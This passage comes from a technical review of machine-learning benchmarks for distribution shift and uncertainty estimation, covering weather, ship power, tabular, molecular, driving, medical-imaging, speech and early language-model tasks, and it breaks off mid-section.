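On a changeable spring day in a temperate city, all ten models might forecast 10 °C with a variance of 9. The total variance is then 9, and none of it comes from disagreement between the models. On a summer day in the Arctic, five models might forecast 4 °C and five 8 °C, each with a variance of 1. The total variance is then 5, of which 4 comes from disagreement. The spring day is riskier for someone trying to avoid large errors, because its total variance is higher, but someone trying to find unfamiliar conditions would be right to use disagreement, which is higher on the Arctic day.

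The table gives the scores for temperature. Both columns are in percent, and higher is better.

| Uncertainty of the temperature forecast | Finding errors (F1-AUC) | Detecting shifted rows (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 52.4 | 66.0 |
| Variance of the ten means | 49.8 | 78.3 |
| Average difference between pairs of forecasts | 50.4 | 79.9 |

The "average difference" also measures disagreement, by comparing whole forecast distributions, including their variances. The results for precipitation were similar. The ensemble's confidence was slightly better than its disagreement at finding errors, but far worse at detecting shifted rows, with an AUROC of 66.2 against 83.7 for the best measure of disagreement.

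The result on detecting shifted data is much stronger than the one on finding errors. Disagreement led by about 14 points in detecting shifted temperature rows. Total variance led by only two or three points in finding errors, on a score with the flaws that Traub and colleagues describe. A different score can reverse the order. On the development data, Lakara and colleagues report an R-AUC (lower is better) of 1.271 for total variance and 1.227 for the average difference between pairs. Malinin and colleagues give 1.227 for a measure they describe as total variance, so one of the two papers may have mislabelled it. A forecaster could reasonably use either measure to find errors, but should use disagreement to find unfamiliar weather.

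### Predicting a ship's engine power

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added a second table, recorded every minute for four years aboard a cargo ship. The model predicts the power at the main engine's shaft from the ship's speed, its depth in the water, the time since its last cleaning in dry dock, and the weather. Operators use such predictions to plan routes and fuel, and a ship could run out of fuel at sea if the prediction is too low.

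The familiar and shifted parts differ in wind speed and time. Stronger wind is a proxy for rough seas, which the sensors don't fully measure. Over time, the sensors drift. Marine growth also collects on the hull, so the same speed in the same weather requires more power. The split therefore combines covariate shift with concept shift.

The benchmark also includes an artificial copy of the data that helps to separate covariate shift from concept shift. It keeps the ship's real conditions and the same split but replaces the measured power with the output of a physics formula. The formula uses only the recorded columns and never changes, so the copy has covariate shift but no concept shift. Another 2.5 million rows sample every combination of conditions evenly, including ones that captains avoid, such as high speed in a storm. The table gives the RMSE in kilowatts for three ensembles. DeepSea,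 the company that supplied the data, built the symbolic model.

| Ensemble | Real, familiar | Real, shifted | Physics, familiar | Physics, shifted | Physics, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1,264 | 1,928 | 1,076 | 1,099 | 1,427 |
| Networks with variational inference | 1,243 | 1,895 | 1,069 | 1,104 | 1,446 |
| Symbolic model | 1,393 | 2,341 | 1,117 | 1,133 | 1,204 |

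The neural networks' error rose by 53 percent on the real data but by only 2 percent on the copy generated from a physics formula. Unfamiliar wind and dates therefore explain little of the increase on the real data. Most of it seems to come from conditions the dataset doesn't record, such as the state of the hull. This inference isn't certain, because the formula is also simpler than a real ship's behavior and so easier to extrapolate.

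The neural networks did better than the symbolic model on real data, partly by exploiting habits in that data, such as slowing down in storms. On the set with all combinations, where those habits no longer held, the networks' error rose well above the symbolic model's.

Despite their larger errors, the ordinary networks had a slightly better R-AUC than the symbolic model on this set, 4.20 against 4.41, because they were uncertain about the rows they got badly wrong. Both Shifts tables thus test robustness and uncertainty together. However, Malinin and colleagues concede in the paper on the ship data that it is unclear how a route planner would use the uncertainty.

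### Holding out a school, a region or a hospital

Other benchmarks for tables cover many more subjects but measure only predictive performance. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) collects 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from finance, education, public policy and medicine. Each task leaves one or more groups of people or institutions out of training and tests the model on them. A model might predict whether a pupil at a school not in the training data will answer the next question correctly, or whether a diabetic patient admitted by a route not in the training data will return to hospital within 30 days.

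The tuned baseline lost 34.5 percentage points of accuracy on pupils from new schools, 22.6 on the repayment of home-equity loans and 14.5 on public health insurance. It lost only 1.3 when predicting income in new regions. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks where a well-tuned baseline had a statistically significant accuracy gap, so these figures don't show how often shift harms models.

In a comparison of 19 methods, none consistently beat ordinary boosted trees. Methods designed to withstand shift did narrow the gap between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the familiar data.

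The gap correlated most strongly with label shift, at about 0.7. A model's accuracy on familiar data and the change in label proportions together explained 99 percent of the variation in its accuracy on shifted data. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the gap and their measure of concept shift. The way the groups were chosen makes label shift likely. The insurance task, for example, separates people by disability status. Suppose 20 percent of the training group and 60 percent of the test group have public insurance. A model that has learned mainly to answer "no" would drop from about 80 to 40 percent accuracy.

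### Whether concept shift dominates in tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, using WhyShift, a collection built from United States census records and traffic data. They trained models on data from one state, city or year and tested them on data from another. They divided each loss of accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and answers.

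To separate the effect of unfamiliar inputs from concept shift, the method reweights the data towards rows that are common in both places, such as 40-year-old teachers with a degree. If a model trained in California still does worse on such rows from Puerto Rico, unfamiliar inputs cannot be the reason, so the loss counts as concept shift. The table shows the results for boosted trees in seven cases. The last column gives the R² of a linear fit that predicts accuracy in the new setting from accuracy in the old one, across many versions of 22 methods.

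| Task and shift | Accuracy lost, in points | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
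| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last case by sampling, because covariate shift was otherwise prominent only over time. In 87 percent of the 169 pairs with a loss of more than eight points, concept shift accounted for more than half of the loss, although the paper's introduction puts the share at 80 percent. They suspect that missing columns cause the concept shift. A census row, for example, has no information about the local economy, whereas a photograph of a cat contains nearly everything needed to label it.

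*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expands the study, covering eight datasets and 172 pairs in its 2025 revision. Concept shift was still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the size of the shift the robust methods were set to withstand.

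Part of the disagreement with Gardner and colleagues comes from differing definitions. WhyShift attributes every loss to changed inputs or changed P(y|x), with no separate category for label shift. Label shift also changes P(y|x), as in the earlier example of pneumonia in January, so the same loss can count as label shift in TableShift and as concept shift in WhyShift.

The choice of cases explains more of it. The 87 percent applies to pairs with large losses, mostly between distant places. Liu and colleagues also examined five common comparisons between demographic groups. In these, a model trained on the largest group was not much worse on the smallest group than the best model for that group, so the relation between inputs and outcome had changed little. The results show that concept shift dominates when a census model is used far from where it was trained, but they do not establish that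 it dominates in tables generally.

The two groups also disagree about whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy after a shift. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81, but they pooled 15 tasks, and some of that correlation could arise because easy tasks are easy in both settings. WhyShift compares models within a single shift, which is closer to what a developer choosing between them needs, and there accuracy on familiar data was often a poor predictor.

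Neither benchmark scores uncertainty in its main results, although concept shift would test it severely. Ten income models trained in California may agree on a wrong prediction for a teacher in Puerto Rico, because nothing in the teacher's row looks unfamiliar. New information is a more promising remedy. Liu and colleagues report that using even a small labelled sample from the new place to choose between models helped considerably. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses a language model to convert each row into features, which can add background about the place that the columns lack. It tests 7,650 moves between places on three of the census tasks.

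### Splitting by time

Many companies train a model on last year's records and use it this year, so the shift they face is gradual. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2025) contains eight industrial datasets for this situation, with tasks such as predicting loan defaults, house prices and the arrival times of grocery couriers. Each model trains on earlier rows and is tested on later ones. The tables are wide, with 103 to 986 columns.

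A review of 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks for tables found 53 that had no other faults but whose data could have drifted over time. Only 15 of these had the timestamps needed to test for drift. Researchers usually split such data at random rather than by time, so a model predicting a courier's arrival on a Tuesday afternoon may have trained on other deliveries from that afternoon, which were affected by the same traffic.

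Splitting the data by time changed the ranking of methods. XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees, lost some of its advantage, and many recent neural designs that had done well on academic datasets lost their lead. Boosted trees and fairly simple networks performed best. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) studies the same setting and proposes a different way to train on such data. TabReD measures robustness to gradual change but does not compare uncertainty estimates.

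Rubachev and colleagues also found leaks in 11 of the 100 datasets, where information about the test answers had slipped into training. One was the familiar part of the Shifts weather data, as researchers commonly split it. Malinin and colleagues also drew their familiar test rows from the same months and climates as the training rows. Leakage may therefore have made their error of 1.52 °C somewhat too low, and part of the rise to 2.37 °C may come from the absence of that leakage rather than from the polar climate.

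### Molecules, materials and graphs

A random split is misleading in chemistry for a similar reason. Chemists often make dozens of variants of one promising compound, so a random split puts near-copies of training molecules in the test set. Benchmark builders use three main alternatives to random splits.

A scaffold split groups molecules by their core of rings and the links between them, then puts all the molecules with a given core in either the training set or the test set. If 1,000 molecules share 50 cores, the model might train on molecules with 40 of the cores and be tested on those with the other ten. In a size split, the model trains on small molecules and is tested on larger ones. In a time split, it trains on compounds measured before a certain date and is tested on later ones, which is closest to how a drug company would use it. For materials, researchers can similarly hold out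 a chemical element or a type of crystal structure.

These splits control how unfamiliar the inputs are, but they do not guarantee pure covariate shift. Two laboratories may measure the same compound with different procedures and get different values, so splitting by laboratory test can also change the label for a given compound.

WILDS contains one molecular dataset, split by scaffold, and scores only predictive performance. DrugOOD, a benchmark for predicting how strongly drug candidates bind to proteins, offers splits by scaffold, size, laboratory test and protein. Like WILDS, it scores predictive performance, so it tests robustness.

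GOOD extends the idea to graphs, which are networks of points and links, such as molecules (atoms joined by bonds) or citation networks (papers joined by citations). For each dataset, GOOD provides one split with covariate shift and another with concept shift. In a covariate split by size, the test graphs have sizes absent from training. In a concept split by size, every size can appear in both the training and test data, but the relationship between size and label changes. A model that has learned to use size as a shortcut will then fail, even though the test graphs have familiar sizes. GOOD, too, measures robustness but not uncertainty.

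GraphLand, from Yandex Research, is a collection of graph datasets that includes realistic shifts over time. During training, a model can either see the future nodes and links without their labels, or not see them at all, as would be the case for a bank scoring customers who have not yet opened an account. The benchmark's stated aim is to study how such shifts affect performance, so it too tests robustness.

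Unlike the other molecular benchmarks here, MUBen tests both robustness and uncertainty. It combines several pretrained models of molecules with methods such as Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, and scores calibration and likelihood as well as predictive performance, mainly on scaffold splits. But a score on a scaffold split alone does not show how much of a model's miscalibration comes from the new scaffolds. For that, a chemist would also need the model's calibration on new molecules with familiar scaffolds.

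## Translations, segmentations, trajectories and speech

In structured prediction, a model predicts many linked values at once, such as the words of a translation, the positions along a forecast path, or the labels of more than a million voxels (small cubes) in a brain scan. Uncertainty is harder to define for these outputs than for a single class or temperature, because several different outputs may be acceptable, the parts depend on one another, and researchers have to choose between scoring each part and scoring the whole.

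### Several right answers and linked parts

Suppose a model has to translate "See you tomorrow" into Russian. "Do zavtra" (literally "until tomorrow") and "Uvidimsya zavtra" ("we'll see each other tomorrow") are both good translations. Most translation models produce one word at a time, so the probability of a whole translation is a product:

P(y|x) = Πₜ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the English sentence and yₜ is the Russian word at position t. If the model gives 0.5 to each of the two possible first words, and 0.98 to "zavtra" after either, both translations have a probability of 0.49. A calibrated classifier with a confidence of 0.49 would be wrong about half the time. Here the model is almost certain to be right, and the low probability reflects only a choice between two good wordings. The same 0.49 could also come from real doubt, for example about whether "bank" means the side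 of a river or a place to keep money. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to know which translations mean the same thing.

Scoring each word separately doesn't remove the problem, because the first word of "Do zavtra" has a confidence of only 0.5 even though it is correct. Scoring the whole sentence by multiplying the word probabilities adds another problem, because each extra word lowers the score. Twenty words at 0.98 each give 0.67, and forty give 0.45. Averaging the log-probabilities over the words corrects for length but can hide a low-confidence word, even one as important as "not". A 20-word sentence with one word at 0.1 and the rest at 0.98 has the same average as a sentence with every word at about 0.87.

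Dependence between the parts of an output also matters when the parts are numbers. Suppose a model forecasts a car's position at 25 moments, with an interval for each moment that is right 90 percent of the time. The whole path stays inside its intervals only 7 percent of the time if the misses are independent, but 90 percent of the time if they all happen in the same scenes. The 25 separate coverage figures are identical in both cases, so they don't show how often the whole path is covered, which is what matters for a vehicle that has to avoid a collision at every moment.

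In 2021, Malinin and colleagues wrote that developing sound uncertainty measures for structured prediction was an unsolved problem. Their Shifts Dataset nevertheless includes two such tasks, translation and vehicle motion prediction, and the results on the two are almost opposite.

### From news to Reddit

The translation models learned from 62 million pairs of English and Russian sentences, mostly formal text from news and parliaments. The familiar test set has 3,000 sentences from a news site, and the shifted one has 3,063 from Reddit, with slang, spelling mistakes, missing punctuation and emojis. Professional editors corrected the English before translators wrote the reference translations, but the models received the uncorrected version. Annotators also marked each Reddit sentence for seven kinds of irregularity, such as slang or wrong capital letters, so researchers can check which kinds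 make translations worse.

The main accuracy measure is BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. An ensemble of three models scored 30.1 on the news and 21.5 on Reddit. Malinin and colleagues attribute the drop to the unusual language on Reddit. Part of the drop may also occur because informal remarks can have more valid translations than news does, and BLEU compares each output with only one of them.

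For single sentences they use GLEU, a related score. The ensemble lists five candidate translations per sentence, and the main measure averages their GLEU scores, weighted by the model's confidence in each. On the news this average was 30.9, while the best candidate in each list averaged 36.8. They conclude that the models could improve a lot by ranking their candidates better. But part of the gap may come from which of several acceptable translations the reference happens to use. If the reference for "See you tomorrow" is "Uvidimsya zavtra", the best-of-five score uses that candidate and "Do zavtra" counts as worse, although readers would be equally happy with either.

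The uncertainty score for a sentence is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the five candidates. It separated Reddit from news with an AUROC of 80.1 percent, so the ensemble was usually less certain about the unfamiliar text. It was much less successful at finding the worst translations. The error, defined as 100 minus the weighted GLEU, averages 72.8 over both test sets. Replacing translations with the references in random order would therefore give an area under the error-retention curve (R-AUC) of 36.4. The ensemble's R-AUC was 34.6, only 5 percent lower.

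That comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensemble. The translation system is strong, but its average error is 72.8 because good translations that differ from the reference also count as large errors. If the errors were spread evenly between about 46 and 100, a perfect order would only reduce the area to about 32. The score may therefore be better at finding bad translations than the figure suggests, but a benchmark with one reference per sentence can't test this.

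Shifts assesses uncertainty in translation, which the earlier robustness challenge that supplied its Reddit development set did not. It covers only one language pair, in one direction. It also gives each sentence a single uncertainty score, which doesn't help a reader find the wrong word.

### Traffic in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

The vehicle-motion task trains models on scenes from Moscow and tests how well they transfer to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Each scene gives the positions and speeds of vehicles and pedestrians five times a second, along with a detailed map of lanes, crossings and traffic lights, but no camera images. The shifted test set has 9,939 scenes, some of them with rain, sleet or snow. Another system has already turned the sensor data into positions, so bad weather affects the model's input only through changes in driving or mistakes in tracking.

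A model may predict up to five paths for a vehicle, each with a confidence, and it also gives one uncertainty score for the whole request. With separate confidences, it can represent that a car at a T-junction will turn either left or right, but some measures don't reward this. Suppose the car is equally likely to end up 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right. A model that predicts both, with a confidence of 0.5 each, always has half of its weight on a point 20 metres from the car, so its average squared error is 200. A model that predicts only the midpoint, where the car never goes, does better, with an error of 100. If the measure uses plain distances instead, both models score 10 metres, so the correct forecast still does no better than the useless one.

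Malinin and colleagues therefore introduced a likelihood score, the corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL):

cNLL = −ln [ Σ_d c_d Πₜ N(yₜ; s_{d,t}, 1) ] − T ln 2π

Here c_d is the confidence in path d, s_{d,t} is its position at step t, yₜ is the true position, T is the number of steps, and N is a normal distribution with variance 1. Lower scores are better, and the last term makes the lowest possible score zero. The sum is inside the logarithm, so one good path with reasonable confidence is enough for a good score. In their numerical version of the junction example, predicting both turns scores about 1 and predicting the middle scores about 51.

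By this measure, the average error of an ensemble of five simple recurrent networks rose from 57.8 in Moscow to 95.0 in the other two cities, but its uncertainty barely distinguished Moscow from the others. The table compares this ensemble with the translation ensemble. Their errors are on different scales, so only the patterns are comparable.

| | Translation | Vehicle motion |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, familiar data | 69.1 | 57.8 |
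| Average error, shifted data | 76.4 | 95.0 |
| R-AUC expected from a random order | 36.4 | 32.6 |
| R-AUC achieved | 34.6 | 10.6 |
| AUROC for detecting the shift | 80.1% | 52.1% |

The other motion models in the main comparison had AUROCs between 50.9 and 52.8 percent, also close to chance. The translation ensemble's uncertainty was therefore better for detecting shift, but the motion ensemble's was much more useful for deciding when a user should step in.

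### Why the motion models missed the shift

Malinin and colleagues suggest that data uncertainty may be high in all the scenes. If most of the uncertainty score comes from ambiguity at places like T-junctions, the score will hardly change between scenes in Moscow and scenes in Tel Aviv.

The retention results fit this explanation. The motion ensemble's R-AUC was 68 percent below the random value overall and 65 percent below it on the shifted scenes alone, so its uncertainty score helps identify errors in both cases. However, the score responds to how hard a scene is to predict, not to where the scene comes from.

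Yandex's sampling is also consistent with this, because it favoured scenes on which the company's own prediction system made mistakes. The Moscow test set is therefore harder than ordinary driving there, and a comparison between routine Moscow traffic and Tel Aviv might have shown a larger difference in uncertainty.

If a few scenes cause most of the error, average error can rise by nearly two thirds between two cities while an uncertainty score that follows error stays near chance at telling them apart. Suppose five of every 100 scenes in Moscow and eight of every 100 in Tel Aviv go badly wrong, and the model is uncertain about exactly those. The average error is 60 percent higher in Tel Aviv, but most scenes in both cities are equally routine, so the AUROC for telling the cities apart is only 51.5 percent.

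Later work tested whether the shift was detectable in the data at all. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, attached two separate modules to the same trained network. One is a small network that learns to predict the size of the forecast error, and the other is a statistical model of the internal features that gives unfamiliar scenes a high score. The researchers point out that a scene can be unfamiliar even when the estimated error is low, and that a vehicle should still drive cautiously in such a scene. The module for unfamiliar scenes did only slightly better than the original scores, with an AUROC of 56.8 percent.

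De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, reached 71.0 percent on the same data. Their method leaves the trained encoder, the part of the network that summarises a scene, unchanged and adds a new output network. It splits the five seconds of observed motion in half, and the new network predicts the later half from the earlier one. The true later half is already known when the car is on the road, so the method can calculate a loss L at once. The score is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to h, the values entering the new network's last layer:

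S = ‖∇ₕ L‖₂

A large gradient means that the network's internal values would have to change a lot to fit what the car actually did.

When De Vita and colleagues used the loss as the score, the AUROC was 51.0 percent, no better than with the scores in Shifts. The difficulty of predicting the recent motion therefore didn't distinguish the cities either, which further supports the explanation by Malinin and colleagues. The gradient did distinguish them, so the shift was detectable and the original scores measured something else.

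The result depends on where one takes the gradient. In this comparison it was 71.3 percent at the last layer, 60.2 percent at the encoder's output and 58.7 percent over all the parameters. An engineer would have to choose among these without test data from the new city. The method also did best on Argoverse, another driving dataset, after De Vita and colleagues removed certain manoeuvres from the training data. Its AUROC for detecting the missing right turns was 71.3 percent, compared with 61.0 for the best of three standard detectors. The corresponding scores were 70.3 and 55.2 for left turns, and 79.2 and 70.8 for high speeds.

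Scoring only the disagreement among the models, which worked well for detecting shift on the weather task, would show how much data uncertainty is to blame. Neither of the motion scores isolates disagreement. One averages the models' log-probabilities. The other also subtracts their standard deviation, which adds some disagreement to the score, but it did no better, at 51.4 percent. If disagreement alone detected the shift to Tel Aviv, ambiguity in the scenes would have been masking the shift in the existing scores. If it didn't, the networks were probably agreeing on their forecasts in unfamiliar streets, which is a more worrying fault.

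Wiederer and colleagues called Shifts the only available dataset for both detection and uncertainty in trajectory prediction. It covers new cities and weather well, but it doesn't test whether the vehicle can find the other cars.

### Finding objects with damaged sensors

A 3D object detector does that earlier job. From camera images or lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, it produces a list of boxes, each with a class, position, size and direction. Researchers have damaged such sensor data much as ImageNet-C damages photographs. MultiCorrupt, for example, applies ten kinds of damage at three severity levels to nuScenes, a public set of urban driving scenes. But *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) found no unified benchmark for uncertainty in 3D detection and built one on nuScenes.

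Calibration has to be measured differently when the output is a list of boxes. Beemelmanns and colleagues use the detection expected calibration error, which groups boxes into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with its precision, the share of its boxes that match a real object. A box matches if its centre is close enough to the object's centre. If a detector outputs 100 boxes at confidence 0.8 and only 60 match, the gap is 0.2.

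They compared several corrections. Isotonic regression learns a rising step function that maps each confidence score to the precision observed on held-out data. Their own addition adjusts the confidence using an estimate of how closely a box's internal features resemble those of correct detections in training. The table gives the calibration error in percent when each class is corrected separately. For the last column, the camera model was trained on scenes from Boston and tested on scenes from Singapore.

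| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, damaged | Lidar, clean | Lidar, damaged | Camera, Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 | 10.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 | 8.5 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Isotonic regression with feature similarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

Isotonic regression with a separate fit for each class cut the error by more than 40 percent on damaged camera data and by more than two thirds on damaged lidar data. Temperature scaling with a single constant for all classes only reduced the camera model's error from 13.0 to 12.3 percent. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that the standard corrections end up close to the uncorrected model under damage, but this doesn't hold for isotonic regression. Adding feature similarity then helped only slightly under damage, though clearly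 more in Singapore. An engineer could therefore get most of the benefit from a simple correction that treats pedestrians, lorries and traffic cones separately.

Deep ensembles are dependable for classifying images, but they failed here even on clean data. Class probabilities from six networks are easy to average, but boxes must first be matched to find which ones refer to the same object. Beemelmanns and colleagues did this by grouping nearby boxes of the same class, which tended to merge neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. For the camera model, detection accuracy fell from 38.3 to 33.2 percent, and calibration was slightly worse than for a single uncorrected network.

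They also checked the stated uncertainty about each box's position, measuring the average gap between stated and actual coverage over all interval levels from 0 to 100 percent. With temperature scaling for each class, the camera model's gap was 1.7 percent on clean data, 3.8 on damaged data and 8.6 in Singapore. Adding feature similarity reduced the Singapore gap only to 8.4. These figures suggest that a new city can disrupt position estimates more than damaged sensors do, although Beemelmanns and colleagues describe the geometry of objects as fairly constant between places. The comparison is not exact, because the detector in the city test had trained only on Boston.

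Both measures leave out the objects that a detector misses. The confidence measure covers only the boxes the detector reports, and the position measure covers only the reported boxes that match an object. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian in fog produces no box for the pedestrian, and so no confidence to score, which means it could be dangerous even if it is perfectly calibrated on everything it reports.

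### Brain scans from another hospital

In a segmentation task, the model labels every part of the input. *Shifts 2.0*, the collection that also contains the cargo-ship data, includes a segmentation task on multiple sclerosis, which leaves lesions in the brain. The model takes a three-dimensional magnetic resonance scan and labels each voxel, a cube one millimetre wide, as part of a lesion or not.

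Malinin and colleagues trained the models on only 33 scans from three French cities and one Dutch city. The shifted test set has 74 scans from Lausanne in Switzerland. The hospitals differ in their scanners, resolution and settings, and their experts followed different guidelines when marking lesions, so some of the shift is concept shift. The Lausanne patients can withdraw their data at any time, so researchers can't download those scans and instead submit a program that runs on them. This keeps the test data out of anyone's training set, but it also makes errors harder to study.

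The usual accuracy measure is the Dice score, which is twice the number of voxels that both the model and the experts mark, divided by the number the model marks plus the number the experts mark. The same number of errors lowers the score less for patients with more disease. If a model finds every lesion voxel but also marks 100 healthy ones, it scores 0.995 for a patient with 10,000 lesion voxels and 0.67 for one with 100. Malinin and colleagues therefore use a version that corrects for lesion volume. The table gives the corrected score and the R-AUC, both in percent. U-Net is a standard convolutional network for segmentation, and UNETR includes a transformer.

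| Model | Accuracy, familiar hospitals | Accuracy, Lausanne | R-AUC, familiar hospitals | R-AUC, Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One U-Net | 67.6 | 55.8 | 2.77 | 9.87 |
| Five U-Nets | 68.9 | 57.5 | 1.76 | 7.40 |
| One UNETR | 69.3 | 56.8 | 1.95 | 6.47 |
| Five UNETRs | 71.4 | 59.5 | 0.63 | 2.88 |

Every model lost more than 11 points of accuracy in Lausanne. The five UNETRs were only two points more accurate there than the five U-Nets, but their R-AUC was less than half as large, so most of their advantage was in identifying doubtful voxels. Monte Carlo dropout, which averaged five runs of a U-Net with dropout, reduced the model's accuracy in Lausanne from 54.4 to 50.1 percent but improved its R-AUC from 9.71 to 7.89. The averaged runs also measured uncertainty by disagreement instead of entropy, so the better R-AUC may come from the measure as much as from the averaging.

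Shift between hospitals can also affect performance more in one direction than the other. In preliminary tests, a model trained on scans from Bordeaux scored 34.7 percent on scans from Ljubljana in Slovenia. A model trained in Ljubljana scored 70.3 percent on Bordeaux's scans, slightly more than the Bordeaux model scored on them. The Bordeaux model had just five training scans, so the amount of data may explain this better than any difference between the hospitals, though it is hard to separate the two.

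The retention curve here replaces individual voxels, which is not how a doctor works. A brain contains more than a million voxels, so correcting the most uncertain 1 percent would mean relabelling over 10,000 of them by hand. A doctor would rather know which lesions to check, or which patients' scans to read in full.

Voxel uncertainties don't convert easily into an uncertainty score for the whole patient. Suppose one patient has 20 clear lesions, each with a thin rim of 50 doubtful voxels where the lesion's edge is unclear. Another patient has a single doubtful spot of 200 voxels that may be a new lesion. Adding up the uncertainty makes the first patient's scan look five times more doubtful, although the second patient needs the doctor's attention more. Averaging over the whole brain makes both scans look almost certain. A useful patient score would have to treat doubt about a lesion's boundary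 differently from doubt about whether the lesion exists.

Malinin and colleagues recognise this gap. They report how well the models detect whole lesions, but leave uncertainty at the level of whole lesions and patients to later work. They also say it is unclear how to show voxel uncertainty to doctors without distracting them.

### Speech in noise

Speech recognition has a much older tradition of testing under altered conditions. Aurora-2, a test set from 2000, mixed recordings of spoken digits with noises such as a subway or a crowd. Such tests control the signal-to-noise ratio:

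SNR = 10 log₁₀ (speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels their power is equal. The correct transcript stays the same at every noise level, so these tests worked on the same principle as ImageNet-C, nearly two decades earlier.

*Speech Robust Bench* (2024) combines artificial and natural shifts. It applies artificial changes to English and Spanish audiobooks and to recorded talks. It also includes accented speech, and recordings of dinner parties and meetings from both near and distant microphones. In a comparison of several popular recognisers, robustness differed between groups of speakers, which an average over all speakers would hide.

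Because the near and far microphones recorded the same conversations, the shift is real but the correct transcript is known to stay the same, which is rare outside artificial tests. If a recogniser makes more mistakes on the distant recording, harder sentences can't be the reason. The Reddit sentences and the scenes from Tel Aviv lack this control.

The standard accuracy measure is the word error rate:

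WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S counts the wrong words, D the missing ones, I the extra ones, and N the words in the correct transcript. A researcher can calculate this without any confidence scores, so a recogniser's good result on noisy audio is no evidence that its confidence is reliable. Confidence has its own history in the field. Telephone systems have long used it to decide when to ask a caller to repeat something, and Malinin and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had extended ensemble-based uncertainty to speech recognition. But neither of the two Shifts collections has an audio task.

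Speech is in one respect an easier place to test uncertainty than translation, because there is usually only one correct transcript, so a recogniser split between "ice cream" and "I scream" risks an error. A researcher could align the output with the transcript, check whether words given a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80 percent of the time, and repeat this for the near and far microphones. Missing words would need a separate test. If someone says "do not turn left" and the recogniser outputs "do turn left", all three output words are correct and may deserve high confidence, but the missing "not" has no confidence score.

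## Free-form answers and actions

Distribution-shift tests on photographs, tables and brain scans depend on a known training set. If a model trained only on scans from France and the Netherlands, a scan from Switzerland is shifted data. Most companies that build large language models don't publish their training data, which may include much of the public web, so outsiders can't tell whether a question about Swiss tax law is new to the model or was in its training data along with the answer. Splitting a set of questions in two doesn't create a distribution shift, because the model may have trained on both parts or on neither.

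Researchers instead change something about the test that should make it less familiar or less informative.

| Change | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New language | Whether ability and confidence carry over to another language | The model has probably trained on that language too |
| New subject | Whether a confidence correction fitted on one set of questions works on another | The new questions may also be harder |
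| Later date | How the model behaves when its training data can't contain the answer | The model may have no way to work the answer out |
| Greater difficulty | Whether confidence falls along with accuracy | Hard questions can come from familiar subjects |
| Degraded input | Whether confidence falls when the input contains less information | The model may have trained on similar damage |

A later date gives the best guarantee that the material is new. If a model's training data end in June, it can't have memorised the result of a November election. But it can't deduce the result either, so it should usually decline to answer, as it should for an unseen class. Difficulty gives the weakest guarantee. In the school science test by Xie and colleagues, a model was almost as badly calibrated on the harder questions after training on the same question set.

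### Three ways to get a confidence

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, as in translation, and researchers often average over the tokens to correct for length.

Another method is to ask the model how sure it is. This stated confidence is available even when a company gives users only the text of the answer.

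The last method measures agreement among a model's answers. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and checks how many answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups' probabilities. Suppose ten answers are all worded differently, but seven mean "Paris" and three mean "Lyon". Counting every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 2.30, the highest possible for ten answers. Grouping them by meaning gives 0.61.

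All of these methods can miss the same error. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat the wrong answer every time, with high token probabilities and high stated confidence.

### Short and long answers

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared nearly 30 uncertainty scores on eleven tasks. These cover question answering, translation, summarising, and checking the claims in generated biographies. For most tasks they use the prediction rejection ratio:

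PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

Each A is the area under a curve that plots average answer quality as the researcher discards more of the uncertain answers. As with the rescaled R-AUC, a score of 1 means the ideal order, 0 means a random order, and a negative score means an order worse than random.

The table gives the ratio for two language models combined, by answer length in characters. The pairwise agreement score uses another model to judge whether each sampled answer implies the others.

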